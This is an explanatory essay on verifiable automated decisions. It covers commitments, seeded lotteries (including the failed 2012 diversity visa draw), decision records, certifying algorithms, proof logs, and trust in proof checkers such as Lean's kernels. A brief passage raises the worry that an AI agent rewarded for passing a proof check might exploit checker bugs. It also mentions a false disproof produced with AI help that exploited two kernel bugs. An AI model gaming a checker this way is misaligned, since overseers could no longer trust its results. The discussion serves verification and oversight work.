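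A zero-knowledge proof rules out the empty commitment, because the city cannot produce the proof without a program that matches *A*. But it doesn't stop the city from deleting the program a year later. Ana could still prove that a rule fixed in advance led to her refusal, but no court could read the rule. The city could prevent this by depositing the program and the key with a court or an archive when it publishes *A*, though it would then have to trust that court or archive to keep them secret.

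### Why random choices need a seed

Many systems use chance for good reasons. Random audits keep tax cheats from predicting whether they will be checked, and a lottery is a fair way to divide a scarce benefit among people with equal claims. But chance also makes misconduct harder to prove. If a rule depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, an operator that reports tails may be lying, but the result alone doesn't prove it because the coin can land tails.

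An operator can exploit this without rigging any single draw. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of winning, and the operator secretly repeats the draw until she wins or it has drawn 20 times. She loses only if she loses all 20 draws, so her chance of winning is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

With 44 draws, her chance would be over 99%. A machine that tumbles numbered balls can produce only a few results an hour, but a computer can run thousands or millions of draws in minutes. The published result comes from a properly random draw, so it doesn't show that the operator discarded the others.

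The remedy starts with a seed, a short random value from which software computes the other random numbers it needs. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so anyone with the seed, the program and the inputs can repeat the draw exactly. Repeating the draw shows that the winners follow from the seed. But the operator may have tried 20 seeds before choosing one, so it must not control the seed.

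Every source of seeds has weaknesses. Officials can roll dice or draw numbered balls in public, but someone could weight the dice, or freeze some of the balls and pick them out by touch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a "beacon" that publishes new random data every few minutes. Some people distrust it because NIST once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door. A draw can also be biased without tampering. The 1969 draft lottery, which selected American men for military service by their birthdays, favoured some parts of the year over others.

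Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources, so that no single party can determine the result. One way to do so is to compute, for each applicant,

*s* = *H*(*a*, *b*, *i*),

where *a* is a secret random value chosen by the operator, *b* is a value drawn in public and *i* is something the operator cannot change, such as the applicant's social security number. As in Felten's airport scheme, the operator commits to *a* before officials draw *b*, and opens the commitment afterwards. If it could choose *a* after seeing *b*, it could try many values and keep the best one, just as it did with the secret redraws.

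A dishonest operator can also see *b*, work out that its favourite has lost, and refuse to open *a*. If the organisers respond by holding a new draw, the favourite gets a second chance, and her probability of winning rises from 10% to 19%. The organisers should therefore fix the consequences of a refusal in advance, and make them severe.

Including the identifier *i* ties each number to a person instead of a place in the queue. Without it, an operator that knew the seed could see that the third number would win and process the person it favoured third. Alternatively, the operator can commit to the order of the cases before anyone knows the seed.

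An employee of the association that ran Hot Lotto, an American lottery game, committed fraud by installing software on the computer that controlled the draw and using what he learned from it to buy winning tickets. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### The diversity visa lottery

Each year the US State Department runs a lottery that offers up to 55,000 visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. By law, it must issue the visas "strictly in a random order". The department numbers the entries from each region roughly in the order they arrive, a computer shuffles the numbers, and the department takes as many entries as it needs from the top of each region's shuffled list.

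The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a federal appeals ruling, describes how the draw for 2012 failed. Almost 15 million people entered, but the new program that was supposed to shuffle their entries took them in the order they were stored on the department's hard drives. As a result, 98% of the winners had entered on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of the entry period. The other 2% won because the database left gaps on the drives at busy moments and filled them with later entries.

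The department published the results on 1 May 2011. People soon complained that nearly all the winners had entered on the first two days. The department closed the results page on 5 May, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results, then voided the draw and held another. A group of the original winners sued to keep their places, and most of them did not win the second draw. The court upheld the redraw because the original draw had been unlawful.

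The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributes the failed draw to poor testing. In November 2010, managers replaced a commercial statistics program that had worked for years with one that a single contractor wrote, tested and installed. The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but the faulty program passed both checks. Senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw had failed.

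The error was discovered because it left a pattern that winners could see by comparing dates. An error that favoured entries scattered over the whole month might have gone unnoticed. Even after the failure, outsiders had to rely on the department's account of it. The lead plaintiff, Ilya Smirnov, disputed the explanation about the hard drives using estimates of how many people had entered each day. The court called this "little more than guesswork", but he had little other evidence because the department held the entries, the program and the drives.

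Publishing the program's code would not have made the lottery checkable, although a careful reader might have noticed that the program didn't shuffle. Kroll and colleagues explain that the software appears to take its random numbers from the operating system, so a correct version would produce different winners each time an outsider ran it. Outsiders would also need the list of entrants, many of whom do not want anyone to know that they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead, but it could then assign a winning number to a favourite after the draw.

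Under the redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose, the department would publish a commitment to its software in the Federal Register long before the draw. It would also commit to every entry. The seed would combine a number that the department publishes before anyone applies, a number drawn later at a public ceremony and a value computed from each entry. After the draw, the department would prove that the committed software, applied to the committed entries, produces the announced winners.

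People who did not enter could check this proof too, which matters for the winners' safety. Some people suspect that the US government picks the winners, and a winner may face reprisals at home as a supposed collaborator. She could use the proof to show that she won by chance.

The redesign would not by itself have caught the 2012 error, because the department could have committed to the faulty program and truthfully proved that it ran. Kroll and colleagues therefore add an audit, in which an oversight body reads the committed code and compares it with the statute. An auditor can also run the program with two different seeds. The 2012 program would have picked the same winners both times, which would have revealed the error.

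The redesign also does not by itself prevent the department from adding "shills", entries with no real applicant behind them, before it commits to the list. If one of them won, officials could give the place to anyone they liked. In 2012 the department was selecting 100,000 winners from about 15 million entries, so about one in every 150 invented entries would have won. Each real applicant could confirm that her own entry was on the list, but not that the others belonged to real people. Kroll and colleagues say that excluding extra entries is technically difficult and point to methods from secure electronic voting, where officials must also show that they added no ballots.

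To prevent false entries by outsiders, the State Department's *Visas* (2026), a rule issued in March, requires each visa lottery entrant to supply passport details and a scan. Gangs had been entering people without their knowledge and then demanding money for the confirmation number, and in 2012 more than 634,000 entries came from a single internet address. The department disqualified over 2.5 million duplicates in the 2025 lottery, compared with 760,079 in 2022, when an earlier passport rule applied. It takes the difference as a sign that the requirement works. But there were also far fewer entrants in 2022. Duplicates equalled about a tenth of entrants that year and an eighth in 2025, a much smaller difference. The rule also doesn't prove that the department itself added no entries, although an auditor could now ask foreign governments whether the passports in a sample exist.

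No scheme of this kind can show that an operator failed to hold a draw it should have held. Rahman (2026) reports in *Green card update* that the department never opened registration for the 2027 lottery. A federal court ordered it to do so in October 2026, but an appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. A Russian lawyer living in Los Angeles filed a new suit on 1 November.

### What a decision record must hold

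A commitment to Ana's file is of little use if the file lacks something the program relied on. Brandes lists what a reader needs to re-derive a decision: the claim, the material considered, the rule and how the operator applied it, and the result. The record should also indicate whether anyone can repeat the decision and which parts they cannot, such as an official's judgement.

Kroll and colleagues add a technical condition. The system must record as an input everything that it takes from its surroundings, because a program that consults a changing database or the clock may give a different answer tomorrow. For Ana, the record would need to include:

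- the exact version of the program, with a reference to its commitment;
- her income for each of the three months, as the program read it on that day;
- any answers that the program obtained from other databases;
- the seed, if the program used chance;
- the result, and the step that produced it;
- anything that an official added or changed.

Such a record can expose a wrong decision. Brandes constructed a record in which the system had marked a change to a registered clinical trial as important. The rule counted a change as important only if it came after the trial had begun enrolling patients, but the record gave a start date later than the change. The record passed all four of Brandes's automatic checks, but a reader who applies the rule to the dates will see the mistake.

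Real records seldom allow this. Brandes examined 25 statements by online platforms, and none included information on whether anyone could re-derive the platform's decision. The EU database that holds the statements has no field for this information.

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a more detailed record for software that chooses how to carry out a request under a set of policies. It would include the request, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, every option considered, and the reasons for each rejection and for the final choice. Chernov compared this record with an ordinary log, which shows whether the system admitted or rejected a single proposal and the reason for any rejection. The new record contained the answers to all six audit questions, while the log contained the answers to two. But Chernov wrote the questions, and some of them, such as what else the system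 considered, concern alternatives that a system judging a single proposal never receives.

Chernov also re-derived ten out of ten decisions from the record alone, without the policies or the original inputs. This result is limited because the test only confirms that the system chose the highest-scoring option among those the record lists as having passed the policies. It doesn't check whether those options really satisfied the policies. Similarly, if Ana's record contained only "income test: failed", anyone could re-derive her refusal from it, even if she earned €900. The prototype's record also lacks some of what a fuller check would need, since it includes none of the circumstances and only an identifier for the request.

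Tests that somebody else wrote are more informative. Chernov also ran the system on policies from a public library that come with expected verdicts. It first got 5 of 42 cases wrong, which exposed an unnoticed flaw in its rule language. After a correction, it got all 42 right. Brandes wrote both the checks and the defects they were meant to find, so the results for five examples supplied with the record format are more informative. All five passed every check, although one applied a rule that depends on when patients enrolled and listed no evidence of that date.

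Operators also need to make the record before the system acts. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that an AI agent should get permission for a risky action only after the system has recorded the proposed action, the current circumstances, the policies that apply and the limits of the permission. Several independent evaluators then approve or reject this record, which goes into a chain that the system can extend but not rewrite. The design protects against a misbehaving agent but assumes that nobody has compromised the record-keeping system. A decision subject who distrusts the operator cannot assume that. If the operator publishes a commitment to each record when it is made, the subject can detect later changes, but not a record that was false from the start.

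## Attaching a certificate that a simple program can check

A commitment can hold a city to one program, but it can't show that the program gives the right answers. The city could try to prove that its program meets the specification for every possible input, but this usually takes far more work than writing the program. A certifying algorithm instead returns a certificate with each output, which a simple checker uses to confirm that the output is correct. The check covers only that output, so the program may still contain mistakes that affect other people.

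*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the method's use in a large software library to an error. In 1991, LEDA, a library of algorithms for networks and geometry, gained a program that tests whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network that the program had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no lines crossing. Mehlhorn and Näher needed several days to find the mistake. Users had trusted the program partly because they knew its underlying algorithm was correct. The two developers decided that a program should prove its answers in a way its users can easily check.

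### The witness property

Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *w* the certificate. The checker reads all three and either accepts or rejects. It has the witness property if the following always holds:

*x* is a valid input, and the checker accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*) ⟹ *y* meets the specification for *x*.

This form of soundness leaves no chance that the checker will accept a wrong output for a valid input. No acceptable certificate exists for such an output, so a dishonest operator could not find one even with unlimited computing power. The operator can keep its program secret, and tampering with the program doesn't matter as long as the output passes the check.

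McConnell and colleagues also require that users can easily understand why an accepted certificate proves the output correct. A log of every step the city's program took on Ana's file would not meet this requirement. A checker could confirm that the program takes those steps, but Ana would still need a proof that a program taking those steps applies the policy correctly.

The condition that *x* is valid matters too. Suppose a program has to prove that Ana is not on an alphabetical register of first names. It can point to two consecutive entries, Amira and Andrea, because her name would have to be between them. If the register is out of order, her name may be elsewhere, so the two entries prove nothing. Confirming the order means reading the whole register, which the search was supposed to avoid. So the verifier has to know who guarantees that the input is valid.

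### Three worked examples

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It is easy to see that 18 divides both, since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18, but not that no larger number does. The certificate for this is the pair of multipliers 4 and −5:

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 − 5 · 198, which equals 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. A program can find the multipliers 4 and −5 by Euclid's method of repeated division. The divisions give 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 · 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18. Substituting backwards from the last equation produces the multipliers. The verifier does not need to carry out any of these steps. If a faulty program answered 9, it could not supply multipliers that give 9, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

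Other problems need one kind of certificate for a yes answer and another for a no. Suppose a city wants to divide its appeal officers into two panels so that no two relatives sit on the same one. Mathematicians would draw a graph, with a point for each officer and a line between each pair of relatives, and ask whether they can colour the points with two colours so that the ends of every line differ. If they can, the colouring is the certificate, and a checker only has to confirm that each line's ends have different colours.

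If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. For example, Berg might be related to Cole, Cole to Diaz, Diaz to Eder, Eder to Frey, and Frey to Berg. If Berg sits on panel 1, Cole must sit on panel 2, Diaz on 1, Eder on 2 and Frey on 1, which puts Frey and Berg on the same panel even though they are relatives. Anyone who doubts the answer can check these five relationships without looking at the rest of the staff. To find such a loop, the program colours one point, gives its neighbours the other colour and continues outwards, recording where each point got its colour. When it meets a line whose ends have the same colour, it traces both ends back until the two trails join. Every graph that can't be coloured with two colours contains an odd loop, but a verifier can check the loop without knowing that.

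The third example is an optimisation problem. A city is converting an old school into *x* flats for three people and *y* flats for two, and it wants to house as many people as possible. The building has room for four flats, only three of which can be large. A large flat costs €50,000, a small one in the attic costs €150,000, and the budget is €300,000. In units of €50,000, the task is to

maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, *x* ≤ 3, and neither *x* nor *y* is negative.

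A solver, a program that searches for the best solution under such limits, answers *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. That plan stays within all the limits and houses 11 people. To prove that no plan houses more, the solver supplies a multiplier for each limit, here (2, 0, 1). Twice the first limit plus once the third gives

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 · 4 + 3, or 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left-hand side is the number of people housed, so 11 is the maximum. The checker has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, because multiplying a limit by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The budget's multiplier is 0, so the proof doesn't depend on the budget, and a larger one would not house more people.

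Whenever a problem of this type has a best solution, some set of multipliers proves that the solution is best. Mathematicians call this strong duality. It is much harder to prove than the addition above, but again the verifier does not need it.

In practice, solvers calculate with rounded numbers and can return wrong answers. McConnell and colleagues report that Mathematica 4.2, a widely used mathematics program, returned 2 when asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2. One remedy is to let the solver find a solution quickly with rounded numbers, then recompute that solution and its multipliers in exact fractions.

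This certificate shows that no plan is better than the city's, but not that the city chose fairly between equally good plans. If several ways of assigning families to the flats house 11 people, each has a valid certificate, and an official could pick the one that favours a friend. To prevent this, the specification has to say how to break ties, perhaps by a random draw with a seed that nobody controls.

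### Solvers that log their proofs

Many public decisions involve whole numbers or yes-or-no choices, such as which family gets which flat. Multipliers alone are often too weak for these. If *x* is a whole number, the limit 2*x* ≤ 5 means that *x* is at most 2, but multipliers can only show that *x* ≤ 2.5. Cutting-planes reasoning also allows rounding, which brings the limit down to 2. A solver may need millions of such steps, so it writes them to a proof log, in which each new line follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The checker reads the log line by line.

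Suppose four families each need one of three flats, and a flat can take only one family. Each of the 12 pairings of a family with a flat has a variable, which is 1 if the family gets the flat and 0 otherwise. Each family's three variables add up to at least 1, so all 12 add up to at least 4. Each flat's four variables add up to at most 1, so all 12 add up to at most 3. The log contains these few additions and the contradiction between the two totals, which shows that no assignment exists.

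The log stays short as the number of families grows, but a log limited to resolution, a more basic rule of logic, would grow exponentially with that number. *PBLean* (2026) describes a log format called VeriPB that uses cutting planes for this reason. Logs can also prove that a solution is the best one. The solver records its solution, assumes that a better one exists, and derives a contradiction.

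Writing the log usually adds little to the running time. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added logging to a solver that tries to satisfy as many conditions on a list as possible. The median increase in running time was 19%, but for a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.61 times as long. With logging, it failed on six of the 701 problems it had solved without logging. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), the median increase was 10.7%, and for a tenth of the problems the running time at least doubled.

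Checking the log takes much longer than solving the problem. In the hitting-set experiments, the median checking time was 588% of the solving time, so a decision that took ten minutes to compute would take about an hour to check. The solver produced answers with logs for 741 problems, and the checker finished checking 712 of those logs within its limit of ten hours each. Faster checkers are in development, but this sort of checker is simple and still slow, so an applicant with a laptop might struggle to run a check that an agency could run overnight.

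Checking the logs has already exposed wrong answers. In the same experiments, Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, falsely reported an optimal solution nine times across four problems. A version of the solver SCIP that calculates in exact fractions gave four wrong results, so rounding errors were probably not the only cause.

A log covers only the mathematical model given to the solver. *RPX* (2026) presents certificates for when an AI agent rewrites an optimisation model to make it easier to solve. The certificate establishes how the new model relates to the old one, but somebody still has to confirm that the old one matches the problem described in words. If the city's planner typed €500,000 instead of €50,000, every later check would still succeed. The same problem can arise when an agency uses a solver to apply its eligibility rules.

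### Counting votes with evidence

Some election rules are complicated enough that a certificate helps the losing side accept the result. The Debian software project uses a variant of one such rule, the Schulze method, in which voters rank the candidates. Suppose 40 voters rank A first, then B, then C. Another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. Then 65 of the 100 voters prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A, so each candidate loses to one of the others.

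The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of preferences, each of which is as strong as its weakest link. The chain from A to B to C has links of 65 and 75, so its strength is 65. The chain from C back to A has strength 60, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, by 65 to 60, and wins.

The certificate for A's victory has two parts. The first lists A's chains to the other candidates, both of strength 65. The second shows that no rival has a stronger chain to A. Every chain to A must end with a direct preference for B over A, which 35 voters have, or for C over A, which 60 have, so no chain to A can be stronger than 60. With 30 candidates there are too many chains to list, but the program can name a group of candidates that includes the rival and excludes the winner. Any chain from the rival to the winner must leave this group, so the checker only has to look at the links that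 lead out of it.

This certificate assumes that the totals are correct. Officials could publish all the ballots so that anyone can recount them, but with many candidates there are more possible rankings than voters, so someone buying votes could tell each seller to rank the minor candidates in a particular odd order and then look for that order among the published ballots. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the totals are correct while keeping the ballots secret.

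If voters mark paper ballots, officials can also check a machine's totals against the paper by means of a risk-limiting audit. Suppose the machine reports that one of two candidates won with 60% of the vote. Officials draw ballots at random, returning each one before drawing the next. They start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.2 for every ballot for the reported winner, and multiply it by 0.8 for every ballot for the loser. If the reported winner did not really win, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A sample of 150 ballots that splits 90 to 60 gives

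1.2⁹⁰ · 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5,

and the officials can stop. If the number stays low they continue, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand.

A 5% chance of missing a wrong result is a much weaker guarantee than cryptographic soundness, although officials can reduce that chance by drawing more ballots. The audit's advantage is that it relies on paper ballots that voters marked themselves, rather than records produced by the counting system. The audit is worthless if someone could have swapped the ballots in storage. Colorado has used risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017.

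### When one answer has no short certificate

If the city wants three panels of officers instead of two, a "yes" is as easy to certify as before, because the division into panels proves it. A "no" is much harder to certify. Sometimes there is a short proof, such as when four officers are all related to one another, but no known kind of certificate is short for every "no". In general, the best available evidence is the log of a solver's search, which can grow exponentially with the number of officers.

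NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer does. McConnell and colleagues show that if both answers to a problem always have such certificates, the problem belongs to both classes. Three-colouring is one of the hardest problems in NP, so if every "no" answer to it also had such a certificate, NP and coNP would be identical, which most theorists doubt.

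People mostly contest refusals, which can be harder to prove correct than approvals. A school can prove that a workable timetable exists by publishing one. But a parent who is told that no timetable would let her child take both music and chemistry may get a proof too long to store, or no proof at all.

Some refusals are easier to certify. A few additions show whether Ana's income is above the limit. Even for the hard problems, many actual cases have proofs of manageable length, and people have certified optimal solutions to some of them. McConnell and colleagues therefore see no reason to restrict the method to problems in both classes.

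They also prove that any deterministic program can return certificates without becoming much slower, provided there is a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program, the proof and a record of the run. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a record of a long run is itself long. The result has little practical use, since certificates were supposed to spare people the need for a correctness proof.

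### Who checks the checker?

A mistake in the checker could let a false certificate through, so the checker has to be more trustworthy than the program it checks. For a long time the main argument for trusting checkers was that they were short. LEDA's program for pairing up as many points of a graph as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The planarity test has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130.

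Even a short checker can test the wrong thing. If it only confirms that a list of applicants is sorted by priority, it would pass a program that deleted Ana and sorted everyone else. The checker must also compare the result with its own copy of the original list, because the program could have altered the list before passing it on. In the city's case, the checker should read Ana's income from the file the city committed to.

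In the slides for his talk *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn recalls that until 2011 he answered doubts about checkers by saying that they were simple. He and his colleagues then began to verify them with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people. For the pairing checker, they proved the theorem behind the certificate. They also proved that the checker always halts and that it accepts exactly the certificates that satisfy the theorem's conditions. Through this work, they found that one of LEDA's checkers, though simple, was incomplete.

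Solver logs now have verified checkers too. *PBLean* describes CakePB, a checker that was proved correct and then compiled into a stand-alone program by a verified compiler. *PBLean* itself works within Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It proves once that its checking function never accepts a bad log, so the function can run at full speed without anyone having to translate each step of each log into a Lean proof. By contrast, nobody has yet formally verified the program that accepts *RPX*'s certificates.

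A Lean proof is a certificate that a mathematical statement is true, and Lean's own checker, the kernel, tests every step against the rules of logic. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted it. The disproof was false and, according to de Moura (2026) in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. The other bug had already been fixed, but Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda.

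Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a system's own kernel had accepted. He compared the extra checker to a spare car that won't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one of them. So a second checker helps, although an attacker who knows both programs can look for a flaw in each.

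A verified kernel offers stronger protection. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one called con-leche under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory contains none. It checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. A fault in the compiler could still corrupt it, so Breitner also had AI translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Some circularity remains, because Lean's original kernel checked con-leche's proof.

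Breitner was motivated partly by a worry about AI. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls that people wondered whether an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but any operator that trains or rewards a system for passing a check gives it an incentive to exploit such bugs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

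The new kernel soon had an important case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, yet a day later the community that maintains Lean certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

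- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement, and not one that merely resembles it.
- The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

Computers can test the last three. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that con-leche accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. Nanoda took 28 minutes. The proof relied on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out simply assuming the result. The checkers worked on a passive copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

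On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of only 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same statements as the original and that six kernels accept it. The check took five hours, with no need for a line-by-line comparison.

The first condition on the list requires human judgement. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a single line: if the Riemann zeta function ζ is zero at *s*, then the real part of *s* is ½, unless *s* is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The negative even numbers are exceptions in the usual hypothesis too, but *s* = 1 is listed because ζ has no value there, whereas a Lean function must return something for every input. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. There was good reason to trust it, because *Formalizing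 zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented the definitions and the statement more than a year before the proof, and experts had examined them. The statement was therefore fixed, like a committed program, before anyone could tailor it to a result.

Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem according to which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. Of about 290 results that OpenAI published in October 2026 with Lean code, around 38 have code that does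 not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

The amount of reading varies widely. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. The best evidence that these definitions were correct was that Axiom's code proved the theorem.

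A checked proof also doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the result. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein, working with several AI models, wrote a 265-page guide to the proof, but the draft of 22 November still takes the central inequality from the Lean code.

If a city wrote its housing policy in Lean, someone would need to read the definitions just as carefully. Suppose the formal rule divides an applicant's total income by the number of months on record. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so an applicant with no months on record would have an average income of €0 and qualify for the supplement. Every kernel would accept the proof that the award follows from the rule.

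## Deriving the decision from written rules

A city that writes its policy in a formal language can check finished decisions against it, and can also use a solver to compute each decision from the rules and the applicant's data. The derivation, the chain of steps from rules and data to the result, is then the justification. Reasons taken from it are faithful because the derivation produced the decision. But somebody first has to translate the law and the applicant's file into logic, and the solver can't detect mistakes in that translation.

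A satisfiability solver takes a list of statements and searches for values that make all of them true. The simplest kind handles only yes-or-no facts. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds arithmetic and other kinds of data, which allows statements such as "the income is at most €1,500". If such values exist, the list is satisfiable and the solver returns them. Otherwise the list is unsatisfiable, and some solvers can prove this with a log like those described earlier.

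### A refusal worked by hand

Suppose the city also pays a family allowance. An applicant needs an income of at most €1,500 a month, at least 12 months' residence, and either a child or a disability. Tomás has an income of €1,620, has lived in the city for 14 months and has one child. Let *I* be his income, *R* his months of residence, *C* his number of children, and *D* the statement that he has a disability. The solver receives three requirements and three facts:

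1. *I* ≤ 1500
2. *R* ≥ 12
3. *C* ≥ 1 or *D*
4. *I* = 1620
5. *R* = 14
6. *C* = 1

Tomás qualifies if all six statements can be true together. Statement 5 is consistent with statement 2, because 14 is more than 12. Statement 6 makes statement 3 true whether or not he has a disability. But statements 1 and 4 together require 1620 ≤ 1500, which is false, so the six statements are unsatisfiable and the city refuses him.

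An unsatisfiable core is a set of statements from the list that cannot all be true together. It is minimal if removing any one statement would allow the rest to be true together. Here the minimal core is {1, 4}, which contains the income limit and his income. These two statements are the reasons for the refusal, and the letter can cite them.

A MaxSMT solver can find the pivotal condition by keeping the requirements fixed and searching for values that satisfy them while contradicting as few of the facts as possible. In this case the solver has to drop only statement 4, so the pivotal condition is his income. The letter can tell him that he would qualify with an income of €1,500 or less if nothing else changed.

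When there is only one obstacle, the core and the pivotal condition lead to the same letter. Suppose Tomás has lived in the city for only nine months. There are then two minimal cores, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and a solver that stops at the first will report only his income. The letter would be faithful but incomplete, like the one that omitted Ana's residence. The pivotal conditions are statements 4 and 5 together, because he has to resolve both conflicts to qualify. A city that wants complete reasons should therefore compute the pivotal conditions rather than rely on one core.

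Pivotal conditions can still leave out alternatives. An applicant who meets the first two requirements but has neither a child nor a recorded disability could qualify by changing either fact, but the solver may return only having a child. If she has an unrecorded disability, she wouldn't learn that a medical certificate would be enough. The city can find the other answer by excluding the first one and running the solver again. It should also weight each fact by how hard it is to change. Otherwise the solver minimizes only the number of changes, and would return a change to someone's date of birth rather than to two entries that the person could easily correct.

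### When a fact is missing

Tomás's file doesn't say whether he has a disability, which makes no difference because he has a child. Suppose it doesn't give his length of residence either. The solver then has no statement 5 and can choose any value for *R*. The refusal stands, and his income is still the pivotal condition. But the letter's promise that he would qualify on a lower income now depends on 12 months' residence, which nobody has checked. The record should show this:

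| Fact | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €1,620 | observed | payslips |
| Residence | at least 12 months | assumed | nothing in the file |
| Children | 1 | observed | birth certificate |
| Disability | unknown | not needed | the child meets requirement 3 |

The city might instead have a policy of treating undocumented residence as zero months. The record would list *R* = 0 with the policy as its source, and Tomás would have two pivotal conditions instead of one. If his income were €1,450, whether he gets the allowance would depend on which approach the city used. A policy on missing facts is therefore part of the decision rule, and the city should commit to it in advance along with the rest of the rule.

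*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps police forces check whether EU law allows them to share or process data. When the rules lead to a conclusion, the system returns it with the legal provisions that support it. When no rule applies because the case description lacks detail, the system uses decision trees to choose which missing fact to ask for. When rules contradict each other, it refers the conflict to an expert, since the most likely cause is a wrongly encoded rule or a missing exception.

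### VERDICT and clinical trials

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the method to clinical trials. Its system, VERDICT, uses language models to translate a trial's criteria and a patient's notes from ordinary prose, then uses solvers to make the decision.

1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into a logical formula. It then looks in the patient's record for the value of each condition and marks it as observed, imputed under a stated policy, or unresolved.
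2. An SMT solver tests whether the formula and these values can be true together. If they can, the patient is eligible.
3. A MaxSMT solver lists the values it chose for unresolved conditions as assumptions.
4. It also finds the smallest set of values whose change would reverse the decision.
5. A language model writes up the result in plain English without changing the decision.

An unresolved condition counts in the patient's favour if any value of it would make the patient eligible. In one example, VERDICT screened a 65-year-old man who was short of breath after a hip replacement for a trial of patients with a blood clot in the lung. It classed him as eligible, although his record confirmed only one entry requirement, that he was an adult. It also listed 12 items to check at his first visit, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. This rule suits a screening tool, because doctors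 examine candidates before enrolling them, but a city that used it to award benefits would pay anyone who left the form blank.

VERDICT's developers compared it with text-only matchers, in which a language model reads both documents and decides by itself. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of patients judged eligible who really were with the share of eligible patients the system found. A perfect score is 1. The first three rows come from a test with 552 patient-trial pairs, and the others from a test with 363.

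| Language model | VERDICT | Best text-only matcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
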